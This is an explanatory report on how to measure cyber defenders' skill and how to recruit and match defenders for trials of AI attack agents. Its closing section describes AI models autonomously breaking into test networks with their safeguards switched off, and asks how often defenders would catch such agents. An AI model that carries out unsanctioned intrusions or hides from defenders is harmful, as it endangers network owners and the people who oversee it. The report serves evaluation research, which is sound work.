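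Expertise matters less in some other tasks. In an experiment on assessing software vulnerabilities, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) found no clear advantage for experienced professionals over students who specialized in security. The paper also cites research from other fields in which experts performed much like novices when their usual rules didn't work in a new situation. A defender's rules about what is normal may also fail on an unfamiliar network.

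Familiarity can also make people less thorough. In another experiment, *Training for the Unknown* (2015), Ben-Asher and Gonzalez trained 160 people to recognize the events of one particular attack. Some received feedback on each kind of correct and incorrect answer, and others received only numerical summaries of their performance. Detailed feedback made people learn faster and detect more accurately, but the summaries improved detection of a new attack. People examined familiar situations less closely than new ones and searched for less information in them. The experiment varied familiarity with the attack, not with the network, but a defender who has dismissed the same alert many times could also start to examine it less closely.

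A detection score therefore describes how well a defender does on a particular network. Suppose that 40% of the variation in scores on one network comes from general skill, 30% from differences in how well people know that network, and 30% from chance. Scores from two tests on that network would correlate 0.70, but scores from tests on two different networks would correlate only 0.40 if knowing one network did not help on the other. The test would look fairly reliable when repeated on the same network, even though much of what it measured would not carry over to another. Even a perfect measure of general skill would correlate only √0.40, or about 0.63, with scores on a single network.

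When all defenders are equally new to a test range (a practice network built for exercises and experiments), familiarity cannot distort their ranking much. But they may all perform worse than they do at work, where they know which machines run which services and which odd-looking traffic is routine. A participant who helped build the range may outrank a more skilled outsider. Giving all defenders time to learn the network before a trial would reduce both problems.

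## Years of experience and professional certifications

Nearly every defender's CV lists years of experience and professional certifications. An employer can check both in minutes, and a researcher can use them to sort volunteers for a trial. In other occupations, prior experience is almost unrelated to how well people perform in a new job. Cyber defence could be an exception, because security knowledge helps people recognize malicious events and professionals know far more than beginners.

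### Experience and the accuracy of estimates

Organizations sometimes ask experts to estimate figures that are hard to observe, such as how often a certain type of attack succeeds. Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, examined how to tell which experts to trust. They ran four surveys on different areas of cyber security, with 271 participants in total, and compared the estimates with actual observations.

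The study then tested whether experience, self-rated expertise and agreement with the other experts predicted an expert's accuracy. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with accuracy. Agreement with the other experts did, with an average correlation of 0.41, which corresponds to about 17% of the variation in accuracy. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable than others tended to have more experience, so experience was more clearly related to confidence than to accuracy.

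The surveys averaged about 68 participants each. A survey of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.20 more than 60% of the time but would detect one of 0.40 about 93% of the time. Experience may therefore have had a small effect on accuracy, but a large one is unlikely.

Agreement among experts can indicate accuracy when they make different mistakes, because their errors partly cancel out. The average estimate is then close to the truth, and the experts near the average are usually accurate. If most experts make the same mistake, they will agree with each other and wrongly appear accurate.

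Estimating is also a different task from detecting. An expert may know how often stolen passwords lead to a break-in and still overlook the one suspicious login in a log. Agreement with the majority could also be a poor guide to detection skill because the best defender in a group may be the only one who notices a well-hidden attack. Scoring defenders by agreement would count that success as an error.

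### Experience groups in the Cry Wolf experiment

Roden measured performance on alerts directly, using Cry Wolf, a web application that imitates the alert queue of an intrusion detection system. Each participant reviewed 50 alerts and decided which to pass on to a senior analyst. The alerts were about "impossible travel", where someone logs in to the same account from two cities in less time than the journey would take. Some of these logins are harmless, for example because the user connects through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in another city. Participants could consult a playbook with typical travel times and a level of concern for each city.

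The results cover 51 people, 25 of whom had a queue in which half the alerts were false alarms. Roden's thesis gives the false-alarm rate for the other 26 as 96%, or two real attacks among 50 alerts. Two later papers on the same experiment, Roden and Layman's *Cry Wolf* (2020) and *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), give it as 86%, or seven real attacks. Neither explains the change. That group's average sensitivity, the share of real attacks detected, is 98% in the thesis and 69% in the 2023 paper.

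Only the thesis breaks the results down by experience. Roden classed participants as experienced in security or network administration if they reported at least a year of such work and correctly answered at least five of seven networking questions. Those who reported the experience but scored lower counted as novices. "Novice+" refers to people who answered at least five questions correctly but had less than a year of relevant experience. Specificity is the share of harmless alerts that a person correctly dismisses.

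| Experience group | People | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Precision expected from the queues alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 36 | 89% | 70% | 49% | about 50% |
| Novice+ | 7 | 99% | 76% | 37% | 34% |
| Software development | 5 | 90% | 69% | 23% | 17–29% |
| Network or IT administration | 1 | 100% | 83% | 20% | 17% |
| Cyber security | 2 | 90% | 72% | 77% | 75% |

Roden considered the high precision of the two security specialists a sign that experience matters, while conceding that the groups were too small for statistical analysis. But both specialists had the queue with 50% false alarms, where the average precision was 75%. In the other queue, which had far fewer real attacks, the average was 17%. The last column shows each experience group's expected precision, calculated from these two averages and how many of its members had each queue. The thesis reports both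 four and five software developers, so their expected precision is a range.

The queues explain almost all the differences in precision. The specialists' precision was two percentage points above the average for their queue. They also finished faster than the other experience groups, in 14.3 minutes on average, but the average for everyone with their queue was 14.0 minutes.

Sensitivity and specificity depend less directly on the mix of alerts, but two people are too few to estimate either. Specificity had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across participants, so an average over two people could easily be off by 20 points. The later papers also report a different number of real attacks and different average scores for both groups, so the whole table may be based on outdated scoring.

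Even with larger groups, this classification could not separate experience from knowledge, because the specialists had to have both. The playbook may also have reduced the advantage of experience, because it gave everyone a list of suspicious cities and journey times that an analyst would otherwise learn on the job.

The experiment does show that people with little experience can perform very differently. Most participants were students, yet the share of alerts they judged correctly ranged from about 50% to 98%. Roden and Layman compared the seven best and seven worst performers in each group on each alert. Of the 50 alerts, 24 separated the best from the worst well in one group, and 27 did in the other. Part of the difference between participants was probably effort, since Roden saw several students rush through the task for course credit.

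A proper test would compare equal numbers of experienced and inexperienced defenders on the same queues. It would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

### What a year of work teaches

Defenders can learn to recognize attacks by judging real ones and finding out whether they were right. A year of work may provide many such opportunities or hardly any. *A Controlled Experiment* describes a study by Dutt and colleagues in which people practised on simulated alerts before a test where 32% of the alerts were real attacks. Those who had practised with 52% real attacks caught more attacks in the test and raised fewer false alarms than those who had practised with 12%.

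Most defenders see a far lower share of real attacks than either group. Roden worked as an analyst at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, where the monitoring system raised about 100 alarms and flagged about 10,000 other notable events a day. Only two to four of these were real incidents. That still adds up to between 700 and 1,500 incidents a year, which is a lot of practice for a small team.

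Threat hunters, who search a network for intruders that its normal defences have missed, may see far fewer. For *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes*, Maxam and Davis (2024) interviewed 11 threat hunters from two organizations in the US Department of Homeland Security for about an hour each. Their teams usually hunt on other organizations' networks for one to four weeks at a time. Only seven of the 11 had ever found an intruder on a mission.

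A lack of timely feedback can also keep analysts from learning from experience. The participants in the Cry Wolf experiment never learned which of their decisions in the main task were right, and *A Controlled Experiment* notes that this resembles real security work. Roden cites a 2018 estimate that organizations took 197 days on average to discover a data breach. An analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert in January may not find out until July, if ever, and by then may not remember why the alert seemed harmless. In the meantime, the analyst may repeat the mistake because it looks the same as a correct decision.

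The same number of years of experience can also cover very different work. The 41 analysts in the interviews that Roden cites had such varied job titles that the interviewers had to define six roles of their own to describe the work, from triage and incident response to forensic analysis. *DoD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026), a current Pentagon briefing, lists 14 roles under cybersecurity, including incident responder, security architect and communications security manager. Ten years as a communications security manager may include no triage. Experienced analysts may also be out of practice at triage, since organizations typically leave it to beginners.

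Changing jobs also reduces the value of experience. Maxam and Davis report that analysts commonly move every two years and that military organizations often rotate people every two to three years. A defender with ten years of experience may have spent two years on each of five networks, rebuilding situated knowledge each time.

The threat hunters disagreed about whether experience is a sign of expertise. Ten of the 11 mentioned experience when they discussed how to recognize expertise. Five were generally positive about it and four had doubts. One of the five saw a correlation between the number of missions and success, but also knew people who had been on a hundred missions and lacked the aptitude. The same hunter thought some newcomers will outperform people who have been on 20 missions.

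Years of experience should predict performance better when a defender has done the same kind of work throughout, has often handled real attacks and has soon found out which decisions were right. As in other occupations, experience should also matter most in the first few years. Employers hiring for a triage job would therefore learn more by asking candidates how many confirmed intrusions they have investigated, with which tools, and how they learned the outcome than by asking how many years they have worked. No study cited here has tested whether the answers predict how well candidates detect attacks.

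### What a certificate records

How well a certification predicts skill depends partly on what its exam tests. Many security exams rely on multiple-choice questions, which mainly test whether candidates can recall facts and recognize the right procedure, such as which port a protocol uses or what to do first after discovering malware. These exams are tests of job knowledge, which predict performance moderately well in other occupations.

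In a hands-on exam, candidates work on a simulated system, where they may have to find a compromised account in a set of logs or remove an intruder from a server. This is closer to a work sample, but candidates know there is something to find and that the exam will soon end. A defender at work usually doesn't know whether the logs contain an attack.

Reducing an examination score to a pass or fail also discards information. Suppose scores follow a normal curve and correlate 0.40 with job performance. The correlation between passing and performance is then only 0.32 if half of the candidates pass, and 0.23 if 90% pass. When an employer hires only certificate holders, holding the certificate cannot predict which employees perform better, even if it helped to select them.

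Retakes make a certification even weaker evidence of skill. A candidate with a 40% chance of passing each time has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. The employer usually sees only the certificate, so this candidate looks the same as someone who passed easily the first time.

### From Directive 8570 to the 8140 series

The US Department of Defense has made certificates part of the formal requirements for a workforce that MeriTalk put at 225,000 people. Its older rules were known as Directive 8570, and the manual with the detailed requirements appeared in December 2005. The rules sorted security jobs into technical and management levels, and each job required a certificate from the approved list for its level.

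In February 2023 the department replaced that manual with DoD's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023), known as Manual 8140.03. The new rules assign each position one or more work roles, such as cyber defence analyst or incident responder, and set requirements for up to three levels of proficiency in each role. Certificates are now one option among several. To qualify, employees need to complete two parts:

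- The foundational part covers knowledge. An employee needs one of three things: an approved certificate, approved training or a suitable education.
- The residential part covers ability on the job. The employee works under supervision where applicable and has to show competence in the tasks of the role. Assessors may use a simulated environment for this.

Employees normally have nine months from the start of an assignment to complete the foundational part and 12 months to complete the residential part. After that, they need at least 20 hours of professional development a year. Parts of the department may set stricter rules, such as requiring two of the three foundational options.

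Isnor counts 61 accepted certificates, 214 government training courses and more than 3,500 educational institutions. A degree or training course must normally be no more than five years old, unless the person has worked in the field continuously since completing it. Version 2.1 of the department's list of accepted options took effect in September 2025, according to DoD CIO's *DoD 8140 Supplemental Guidance* (2025). It was still current in October 2026, according to the careers guide *DoD 8140 Certification List (2026)*.

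Experience can replace the foundational part only for civilian employees who already held a position in cybersecurity, information technology or a supporting role when the manual took effect, or for roles where no suitable certificate, training or education exists. A supervisor or qualified senior colleague has to nominate the employee, and a team of at least two people then checks their knowledge against the core tasks of the role. Years of experience alone are not enough, and the employee still has to complete the residential part.

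The department set its first deadlines in DoD CIO's *DoD 8140 Implementation Timelines* (2023) and has since added or changed some. All of them fall on 15 February.

| Part of the workforce | Foundational part | Residential part |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2025 | 2026 |
| Information technology and supporting roles | 2026 | 2027 |
| Cyber intelligence | 2026 | 2027 |
| Cyber effects (includes offensive operators and some network analysts) | 2027, originally 2026 | 2027 in the original plan |
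| Data and AI | 2028 | – |
| Software engineering | 2028 | – |

Both deadlines for most defenders have therefore passed. The heads of the department's components can still grant a waiver when operational or staff constraints are severe, normally for no more than six months and never twice in a row.

Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* that a senior official presented new plans in November 2026 to make AI a basic part of cybersecurity training. An older certificate does not show whether its holder has learned this material.

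### Evidence on certified defenders

The department accepts a certificate for a role only if its content matches at least 70% of the role's core tasks, knowledge and skills. An independent reviewer checks the match before a board votes on it. The organization that issues the certificate must also be accredited under an international standard and renew that accreditation within five years.

According to Isnor, the department used an AI tool to help match certificates to roles until July 2025, then switched to human experts. In eight weeks, these experts reviewed 21 certificates for 11 cybersecurity roles and judged which proficiency level each certificate suited. The department calls this validation. The process can show that an examination covers relevant subjects, but it does not measure whether people who pass do the job better than people who fail.

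There is very little public evidence on whether certifications predict a defender's skill. None of the studies cited here reports a correlation between holding a certificate and the number of attacks a defender detects. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez compared people by their security knowledge, and Roden compared people by their experience and their answers to a few networking questions, so neither experiment isolates the effect of a certificate.

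The evidence on knowledge allows a rough, indirect estimate of how well certificates predict detection. Suppose that holding a certificate correlates 0.60 with security knowledge, that knowledge correlates 0.30 with detection, and that certificates have no other connection to detection. The correlation between certificates and detection would be 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, so certificates would account for about 3% of the variation in detection. A study would need about 240 defenders to have an 80% chance of finding a correlation that small. Certificates could predict detection better if they also indicate persistence or interest in the field.

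The new rules could help produce better evidence, because the department's annual reports record whether people qualified through education, training or a certificate and, for cybersecurity roles, whether they completed the residential part. Researchers could compare the residential results of people who took different routes. But the reports due in early 2026 recorded those results only as yes or no, and people with different backgrounds choose different routes. A stronger study would give certified and uncertified defenders with similar experience the same queue of alerts.

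The most direct evidence so far is the opinion of practitioners. Maxam and Davis asked the threat hunters how to recognize expertise, and six of the 11 did not consider certificates a good measure. One doubted that a certificate guarantees even basic knowledge, saying that plenty of certified people "don't know what they're talking about".

The hunters were not much more positive about the alternatives. Five mentioned their organization's internal certificate, and three of them called it irrelevant or poorly implemented, although one said it helped the team work with other government teams. Two inexperienced hunters favoured training as a sign of expertise, while four others criticized it. An experienced hunter saw only a weak correlation between the number of courses taken and success.

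Five hunters looked for people who practise security in their own time, for example by entering hacking competitions. Maxam and Davis warn that this could penalize good analysts who have little free time. Each proposed indicator was opposed by at least one hunter.

These answers come from a small group, six of whom had previously worked with one of the researchers, so the proportions may not hold for the profession. The hunters also judged their colleagues without a full record of which intruders each one had missed. Some of the hunters worked at the Coast Guard, which falls under the Defense Department's rules, so they may have had similar credentials. This range restriction may have made certificates look less useful than they are.

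### Certificates as a minimum standard

The strongest argument for certificates is that they can keep out people who lack basic knowledge. The stated purpose of the department's own rules is only to define minimum requirements for each role. A minimum standard can be useful even if it can't be used to rank the people who meet it.

Imagine 100 applicants, of whom 60 are competent. Suppose that 90% of the competent applicants have a certificate, compared with 40% of the others.

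| | Competent | Not competent | Share competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a certificate | 54 | 16 | 77% |
| Without a certificate | 6 | 24 | 20% |

Hiring only from the first row, the certified applicants, would raise the share of competent people from 60% to 77%. The hunters' complaint would still be true, because 16 of the 70 certified applicants are not competent. The employer would also lose six competent people who are not certified, and the certificate would not help to find the best of the 54 competent people who are.

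The benefit of a certificate depends on how many incompetent people pass. If 80% of incompetent applicants also had a certificate, the share of competent people among certificate holders would be 63%, barely better than hiring at random. Finding the real figure for a certificate requires measuring the performance of people with and without it.

A shared standard also gives people from different organizations some common vocabulary, and an employee who moves to another part of the department may not have to prove the same knowledge again. It lets employers check outsiders quickly, which matters most for contractors because they must meet the foundational requirement on the day they start. Contractors have to complete the residential part only if their contract requires it, so a certificate may be the only formal check on their skill.

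## Personality, work ratings and performance in exercises

A defender's results depend partly on how the person works, which a certificate doesn't show. Air Force specialists often mentioned effort and teamwork when they described their most successful cyber colleagues. Researchers have compared traits like these with supervisors' ratings and results in exercises.

### Ratings of 139 cyber security workers

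Dreibelbis (2019), in *From C++ to Conscientiousness*, assessed 139 cyber security employees in two industries and asked their supervisors to rate their performance. The employees held several kinds of job, not all of which involved watching for intruders. Lif and colleagues report that 5 of the 12 predictors correlated significantly with the ratings. The intervals and shares below are calculated from their figures.

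| Predictor | Correlation with ratings | 95% interval | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning orientation (wanting to master new things) | 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.46 | 10% |
| Conscientiousness (being careful and persistent) | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.44 | 9% |
| Problem-solving | 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.44 | 8% |
| Error detection | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.38 | 5% |
| Emotional stability | 0.17 | 0.00 to 0.33 | 3% |
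| Technical knowledge | Not significant | – | – |

Testing 12 predictors raises the risk of a false positive. If none of them were related to performance and they were independent of each other, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant. Learning orientation, conscientiousness and problem-solving would pass a strict correction for this, while error detection would narrowly fail and emotional stability would clearly fail. The error detection result is still interesting because the Swedish developers could not tell from their own test whether this ability matters in cyber work.

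Dreibelbis also fitted a statistical model in which ability, personality and motivation affect performance through problem-solving. Under this model, people who are keen to learn become better at solving problems, which improves their work. The correlations cannot confirm that causal order, because success at solving problems could also make people keener to learn.

Computer and cyber certifications were unrelated to the ratings and to the other predictors. This agrees with the threat hunters who doubted that certifications indicate skill, although many of the certifications may have been irrelevant to the holder's job.

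### Why technical knowledge may not show up in ratings

Supervisors see whether someone finishes tasks and takes on unfamiliar problems, which is close to what questionnaires on conscientiousness and learning orientation measure. But they may never learn of missed attacks, so they may rate a careful employee above a colleague who catches more intruders.

Employers also hire cyber security staff partly for their technical knowledge, which causes range restriction. If knowledge correlates 0.35 with performance among all applicants, and hiring halves the spread of knowledge, the correlation among employees is only 0.18. If the supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the expected observed correlation falls to 0.14. A study of 139 people would miss a correlation that small more than 60% of the time.

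Employers find it harder to judge diligence before hiring, so employees probably still differ a lot in it. The mix of jobs may also have hidden the value of knowledge, because a specialist can know everything the job requires and still do badly on questions about other fields. The result therefore does not contradict the experiments in which people with security knowledge detected more malicious events than novices. It suggests that an employer who tests the general technical knowledge of people who all have plenty of it will learn little about how supervisors will later rate them.

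Personality questionnaires may predict less well in real hiring than in research, because applicants can exaggerate their diligence and eagerness to learn.

Some studies describe the personality of people in cyber jobs without testing who performs well. Lif and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Strang, who found that military cyber security personnel were more suspicious than other military personnel, and that suspicion increased with years in cyber roles. The work may make people more suspicious, or less suspicious people may leave. More suspicion isn't necessarily an advantage, since it also leads to more false alarms.

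### Self-regulation in a Norwegian exercise

In *Self-Regulation and Cognitive Agility in Cyber Operations* (2019), Jøsok, Lugo and colleagues studied final-year cadets at the Norwegian Defence Cyber Academy. During a four-day exercise in November 2017, teams of about ten cadets defended their networks against three security professionals, whose attacks included overloading services and installing remote access tools. The analysis covers 23 cadets with an average age of about 23.

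Before the exercise, the cadets completed a 63-item questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control one's own thoughts, emotions and actions. One item asks whether they have personal standards and try to live up to them. During the exercise, they marked a point on a chart every hour from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. to show what they were thinking about. The chart's horizontal axis runs from cyberspace to the physical world, and its vertical axis from tactical to strategic. A cadet analysing malware alone would mark the lower left, and one considering what the malware meant for the whole operation would mark a higher point.

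The researchers added up the distances between each cadet's successive points as a measure of cognitive agility. This measure correlated 0.69 with self-regulation, which they report explained 43% of the variation in agility after an adjustment for sample size. Their regression statistics fit a sample of 16 cadets, not 23, probably because some questionnaires were incomplete. With 16 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.29 to 0.88.

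Agility is only a stand-in for performance. The analysis does not include how many attacks the cadets detected, how fast they responded or how others rated their performance. Jøsok and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on how to measure cyber operators' performance, and they call for studies with better measures. They argue that agility is relevant because their group's earlier work linked it to performance. In *Cyber Operator Competencies*, Jøsok (2020) proposes agility itself as a performance measure.

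More movement on the chart may not mean better defence. Scores on the part of the self-regulation questionnaire about triggering change correlated −0.66 with agility. The researchers suggest that cadets stop moving around when they find something that needs closer study, such as a suspicious address. If so, a cadet who found the intruder by spending three hours on that address would get a low agility score.

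Part of the correlation could also come from how diligently cadets filled in the chart. Skipping a point can only shorten the total distance or leave it unchanged, so cadets who remembered to mark their position every hour would tend to appear more agile. People with good self-regulation are probably also better at remembering to do this.

### Experience and tool habits in Tracer FIRE

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, runs a training exercise that does record results. In Tracer FIRE (Forensic and Incident Response Exercise), teams receive points for solving puzzles about a simulated attack, such as finding an archive file with altered dates on a flash drive, or extracting malware from a document and working out what it does. These tasks resemble investigation more than triage, because participants already know that an attack has happened.

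In *Factors Impacting Performance in Competitive Cyber Exercises* (2014), Silva, McClain and colleagues logged the software use of 11 security professionals. In *Measuring Human Performance within Computer Security Incident Response Teams* (2015), McClain, Silva and colleagues did the same for 26 participants and compared the logs with the participants' reported experience.

| Characteristic or habit | Result | Correlation | Source |
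|---|---|---|---|
| Most experience in any single topic or tool | Points | 0.50 | McClain and colleagues |
| Experience added up over all topics and tools | Points | −0.01 | McClain and colleagues |
| Number of different tools used | Points | 0.49 | McClain and colleagues |
| Average time per answer | Share of answers correct | 0.64 | Silva and colleagues |
| Use of general-purpose tools, such as spreadsheets | Points | 0.74 | Silva and colleagues |
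| Switching between tools | Number of wrong answers | 0.88 | Silva and colleagues |
| Switching to a web browser | Number of wrong answers | 0.76 | Silva and colleagues |

Participants with substantial experience in one area did better than those with a little experience in many. A recruiter who only adds up a candidate's experience would miss this difference. Silva and colleagues think general-purpose tools help people sort data and see patterns. They also think frequent switching can mean someone is lost and trying things at random.

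The correlations in the smaller study are large, but their test statistics are consistent with a sample of only ten people. The interval for the correlation with time per answer runs from 0.02 to 0.90. Several of the correlations are also between two counts. Participants submitted 29 answers on average and got only a quarter right, so someone who was more active would usually switch tools more often and give more wrong answers. Dividing both counts by hours worked would show whether switching itself was associated with mistakes.

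In the larger study, experience with Wireshark, a program that records and displays network traffic, was the strongest predictor of points. Together with experience in two kinds of reverse engineering (working out how a program functions), it explained 73% of the variation in points. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose these three predictors from 14. With 26 people, 14 predictors made of random numbers would together explain 56% of the variation on average.

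An even bigger problem is that participants worked in teams and could help each other freely, but only the person who submitted an answer got points for it. Only 12 of the 26 participants submitted anything, so at least 14 had no points. Those with the most experience in a single area were more likely to submit. Wireshark experience may therefore have predicted who entered the team's answers as well as who solved the puzzles. The points also depended on the organisers' guesses about how hard each puzzle was.

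Abbott, McClain and colleagues (2015) analysed the same 26 people in more detail in *Automated Performance Assessment in Cyber Training Exercises*. They divided the logs into 379 blocks of work, each aimed at one goal and lasting about 17 minutes on average. General habits, such as the length of a block and the number of tools used in it, explained less than 5% of the variation in whether someone submitted an answer and less than 3% of the variation in whether an answer was wrong. None of these habits significantly predicted a correct answer.

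Use of particular programs explained somewhat more, 9 to 12%. But one of the useful programs was a Java decompiler, which turns a finished Java program back into readable code, and its value depends on how many puzzles involve Java. Greater use of the Chrome browser was associated with correct answers, although the earlier study had linked switching to a browser with wrong answers.

The two analyses also found different results for the number of tools used. People who used more tools over the whole exercise earned more points, perhaps because they tried more kinds of puzzle, but using more tools within one block of work was associated with wrong answers. An employer can't tell from the number of tools on a candidate's CV which pattern the candidate will follow.

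An earlier Tracer FIRE study by Carbajal, Stevens-Adams and colleagues (2012), *Enhanced Training for Cyber Situational Awareness in Red versus Blue Team Exercises*, examined personality and ability among 13 Sandia employees with an average age of 22. Emotional stability explained 30% of the variation in points among the 11 people with personality scores, but it was not significant at the 5% level when tested alone. A test of verbal comprehension and memory explained 47% among nine people (p = 0.041). Both samples are too small to give a useful estimate of the size of the effect.

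Several studies link emotional stability to better performance. It had a weak positive correlation with supervisors' ratings, and Air Force officers who became stressed under pressure got lower course grades. These results make a small benefit plausible, but none of the studies measured whether calm people detect more attacks.

The 2012 exercise also showed that points were a limited criterion, because they measured how many puzzles a team could solve but not how well its members understood the attack. At the end, each of the three teams drew a diagram of the whole attack, in which several intruders worked together. All three had solved most of the puzzles that contained parts of the story, but only one team recognised any of the 13 places where the intruders' actions connected, and it found seven.

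### A short practical task as a predictor

An employer can also give each candidate a work sample, such as an hour of judging alerts on a test range. Candidates must use their knowledge, reasoning and attention together, and they can't raise their score by describing themselves favourably. People without certificates can also show their skill this way. Work samples predict performance moderately well in other occupations, and they resemble a defender's job more closely than the other measures discussed here.

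*Investigating Cyber Performance* (Cole, 2021) used such a task with 16 analysts at Purdue University who had one to ten years of experience with intrusion detection systems. Each analyst judged 40 alerts, 2 of which were threats, in a simulator called CIAT, using lists of attack signatures, network addresses and recorded traffic. An alert was a threat only if the evidence contained every element of the signature.

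The analysts caught 84% of the real attacks but also flagged 32% of the harmless alerts, so only 12% of the alerts they flagged were real attacks. Their accuracy ranged from 38% to 95%. Scores on tests of spatial attention and task switching explained 53 to 60% of the variation in accuracy.

Because 38 of the 40 alerts were harmless, accuracy almost entirely measures how well someone dismisses harmless alerts. The published ranges imply that the analyst with the top score, 95%, flagged nothing and missed both attacks. The attention tests may predict who avoids false alarms, but the accuracy scores are not evidence that the tests predict who catches intruders. The share of the variation in accuracy that the tests explain is also very uncertain, because only 16 people took part.

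With only two attacks to detect, each analyst's sensitivity could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If one candidate catches 75% of such attacks in the long run and another catches 50%, the weaker candidate will do at least as well as the stronger one on 48% of two-attack tests. With 20 attacks, this falls to about 6%. A short work sample therefore needs many small attacks, even if real networks have far fewer. A long investigation of a single intrusion is more realistic but gives much less information for comparing candidates.

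Familiarity with the software also affects the score. Cole gave the analysts five minutes to practise with the simulator. That may be enough for someone who uses a similar program every day, but another skilled defender may spend much of the test looking for the right button. Familiarity may also partly explain the strong result for Wireshark in Tracer FIRE, since the organisers provided that program. Employers can reduce the problem by allowing more practice and not scoring it. Those who need someone to start work immediately with a particular tool may prefer to count familiarity as part of the skill.

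Candidates should also work alone if the aim is to compare individuals. If members of five-person teams have unrelated levels of skill and contribute equally to a shared score, each person's skill correlates only 0.45 with that score. A predictor that correlates 0.50 with individual skill would then correlate 0.22 with the shared score. Team exercises are useful for testing cooperation, which an individual task cannot measure.

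A work sample measures maximum performance, while conscientiousness may matter more for typical performance. The two measures could complement each other, but none of the studies described here tested them together on detection.

There is also little evidence that a work sample predicts how well defenders will later perform. Cole used the simulator as the criterion and did not follow the analysts at work, and Lif and colleagues did not report the validity of Sweden's practical test. In 2025, Kersten, of Eindhoven University of Technology, presented a skills test for security analysts developed with a commercial security operations centre (a team that monitors networks for attacks). A three-month trial with three aspiring analysts suggested that the test could track their progress and show the centre how well its training worked. Three people are far too few to estimate a correlation, and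 the full validation is still to come.

If a work sample predicts defenders' performance as well as it does in other occupations, with a validity of 0.33, its expected correlation with ratings that have a reliability of 0.60 is about 0.26. A study would need about 115 defenders to have an 80% chance of detecting this correlation. Fewer might be enough if researchers compared the work sample with later results on a longer set of planted attacks, which could be more reliable than ratings. A work sample that uses the same attack for everyone could also help researchers compare the defenders in a trial of AI attack agents.

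## Choosing and matching defenders for trials of AI attack agents

An AI attack agent is an AI system that plans and carries out an intrusion on its own. Its success depends partly on the network and the people defending it, but most tests so far have had no defenders.

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest test network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the network as a simulated company with three separate domains and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Automated software protected the machines, but no security team watched the network, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI switched off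 the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models easier access than AISI intended.

A security team would have had about two shifts to notice the typical attack. But the models received only an objective, so they had little reason to hide except from the automated protection. In April 2026 AISI had pointed out that its earlier test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. NIST, the US standards agency, gave the same warning when the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed one of those networks in one of ten attempts. These results show what the models can do on a network that nobody is watching, but not how often a defender would catch them.

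The research organisation RAND reached a similar conclusion in June. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to an earlier set of hacking challenges. People using 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder tasks, but an AI agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers argue that evaluations now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warn that such tests cost far more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. If an agent evades 70% of a group of defenders, it may be very good at hiding, or the defenders may be weak.

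The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI is building harder evaluations with active defences. If the evaluations include human defenders, AISI will have to decide whom to recruit and what to measure about them.

### Who defended in two exercises in 2026

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in April 2026, ten teams of eight US students defended simulated company networks for two days. The attackers were security professionals, some of whom directed AI agents. An eleventh team of up to 32 AI agents, entered by the AI company Anthropic, came seventh (The Star, *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown*, 2026).

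All ten student teams had won a regional contest. Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) lists the winning team members' degree subjects and says they had won another national contest shortly before. Neither account mentions a skill test for individual students. The organisers scored whole teams on detecting and responding to attacks, keeping services running and completing business tasks, so there were only ten results for 80 students.

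The AI team's seventh place is also hard to interpret because the student teams faced different attackers. Two professionals who relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude Code attacked the AI team, while their colleagues attacked the student teams, so it is unclear how the students would have done against those two.

In October 2026 the Russian company Positive Technologies held a Standoff exercise in which corporate security teams spent eight hours investigating attacks by people and AI agents. The teams had to reconstruct each attack and determine whether a person or an agent carried it out. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, describes the defenders only by sector, such as banking, retail and telecoms. He reports the winners and some awards but no measure of the teams' skill before the exercise. An automated defence system also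 took part, but the organisers published no score that would allow comparison with the human teams.

Positive Technologies has since begun to collect more detailed information on its training platform. *Кто умеет ловить хакеров, а кому ещё рано* (Antipov, November 2026) reports that the platform now keeps a table of known attack techniques for each person and marks each technique once they solve a task involving it. The company also plans to add AI attackers. These tables could help describe the defenders in a trial, but a mark shows only that someone has solved a task, not how reliably they would notice the technique among harmless activity.

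### Measuring participants before the trial

Researchers who study human attackers already test participants' skills before their experiments. The GAMBiT project examined whether a network can exploit attackers' cognitive biases, for example with fake administrator accounts. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave volunteers a skills test that decided who could take part and whether they joined the expert or the open division. Those who passed spent two days attacking a simulated company.

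| Stage | First experiment | Second experiment (both groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Interested | 96 | 238 |
| Passed the initial screening | 56 | 147 |
| Completed the skills test | 45 | 103 |
| Passed the skills test | 27 | 73 |
| Scheduled | 25 | 64 |
| Completed the two days | 19 | 42 |

At the second experiment's rates, researchers would need to start with about 227 interested people and schedule about 61 of them to get 40 participants. The skills test also removed the weakest volunteers, so the results apply to attackers skilled enough to pass it.

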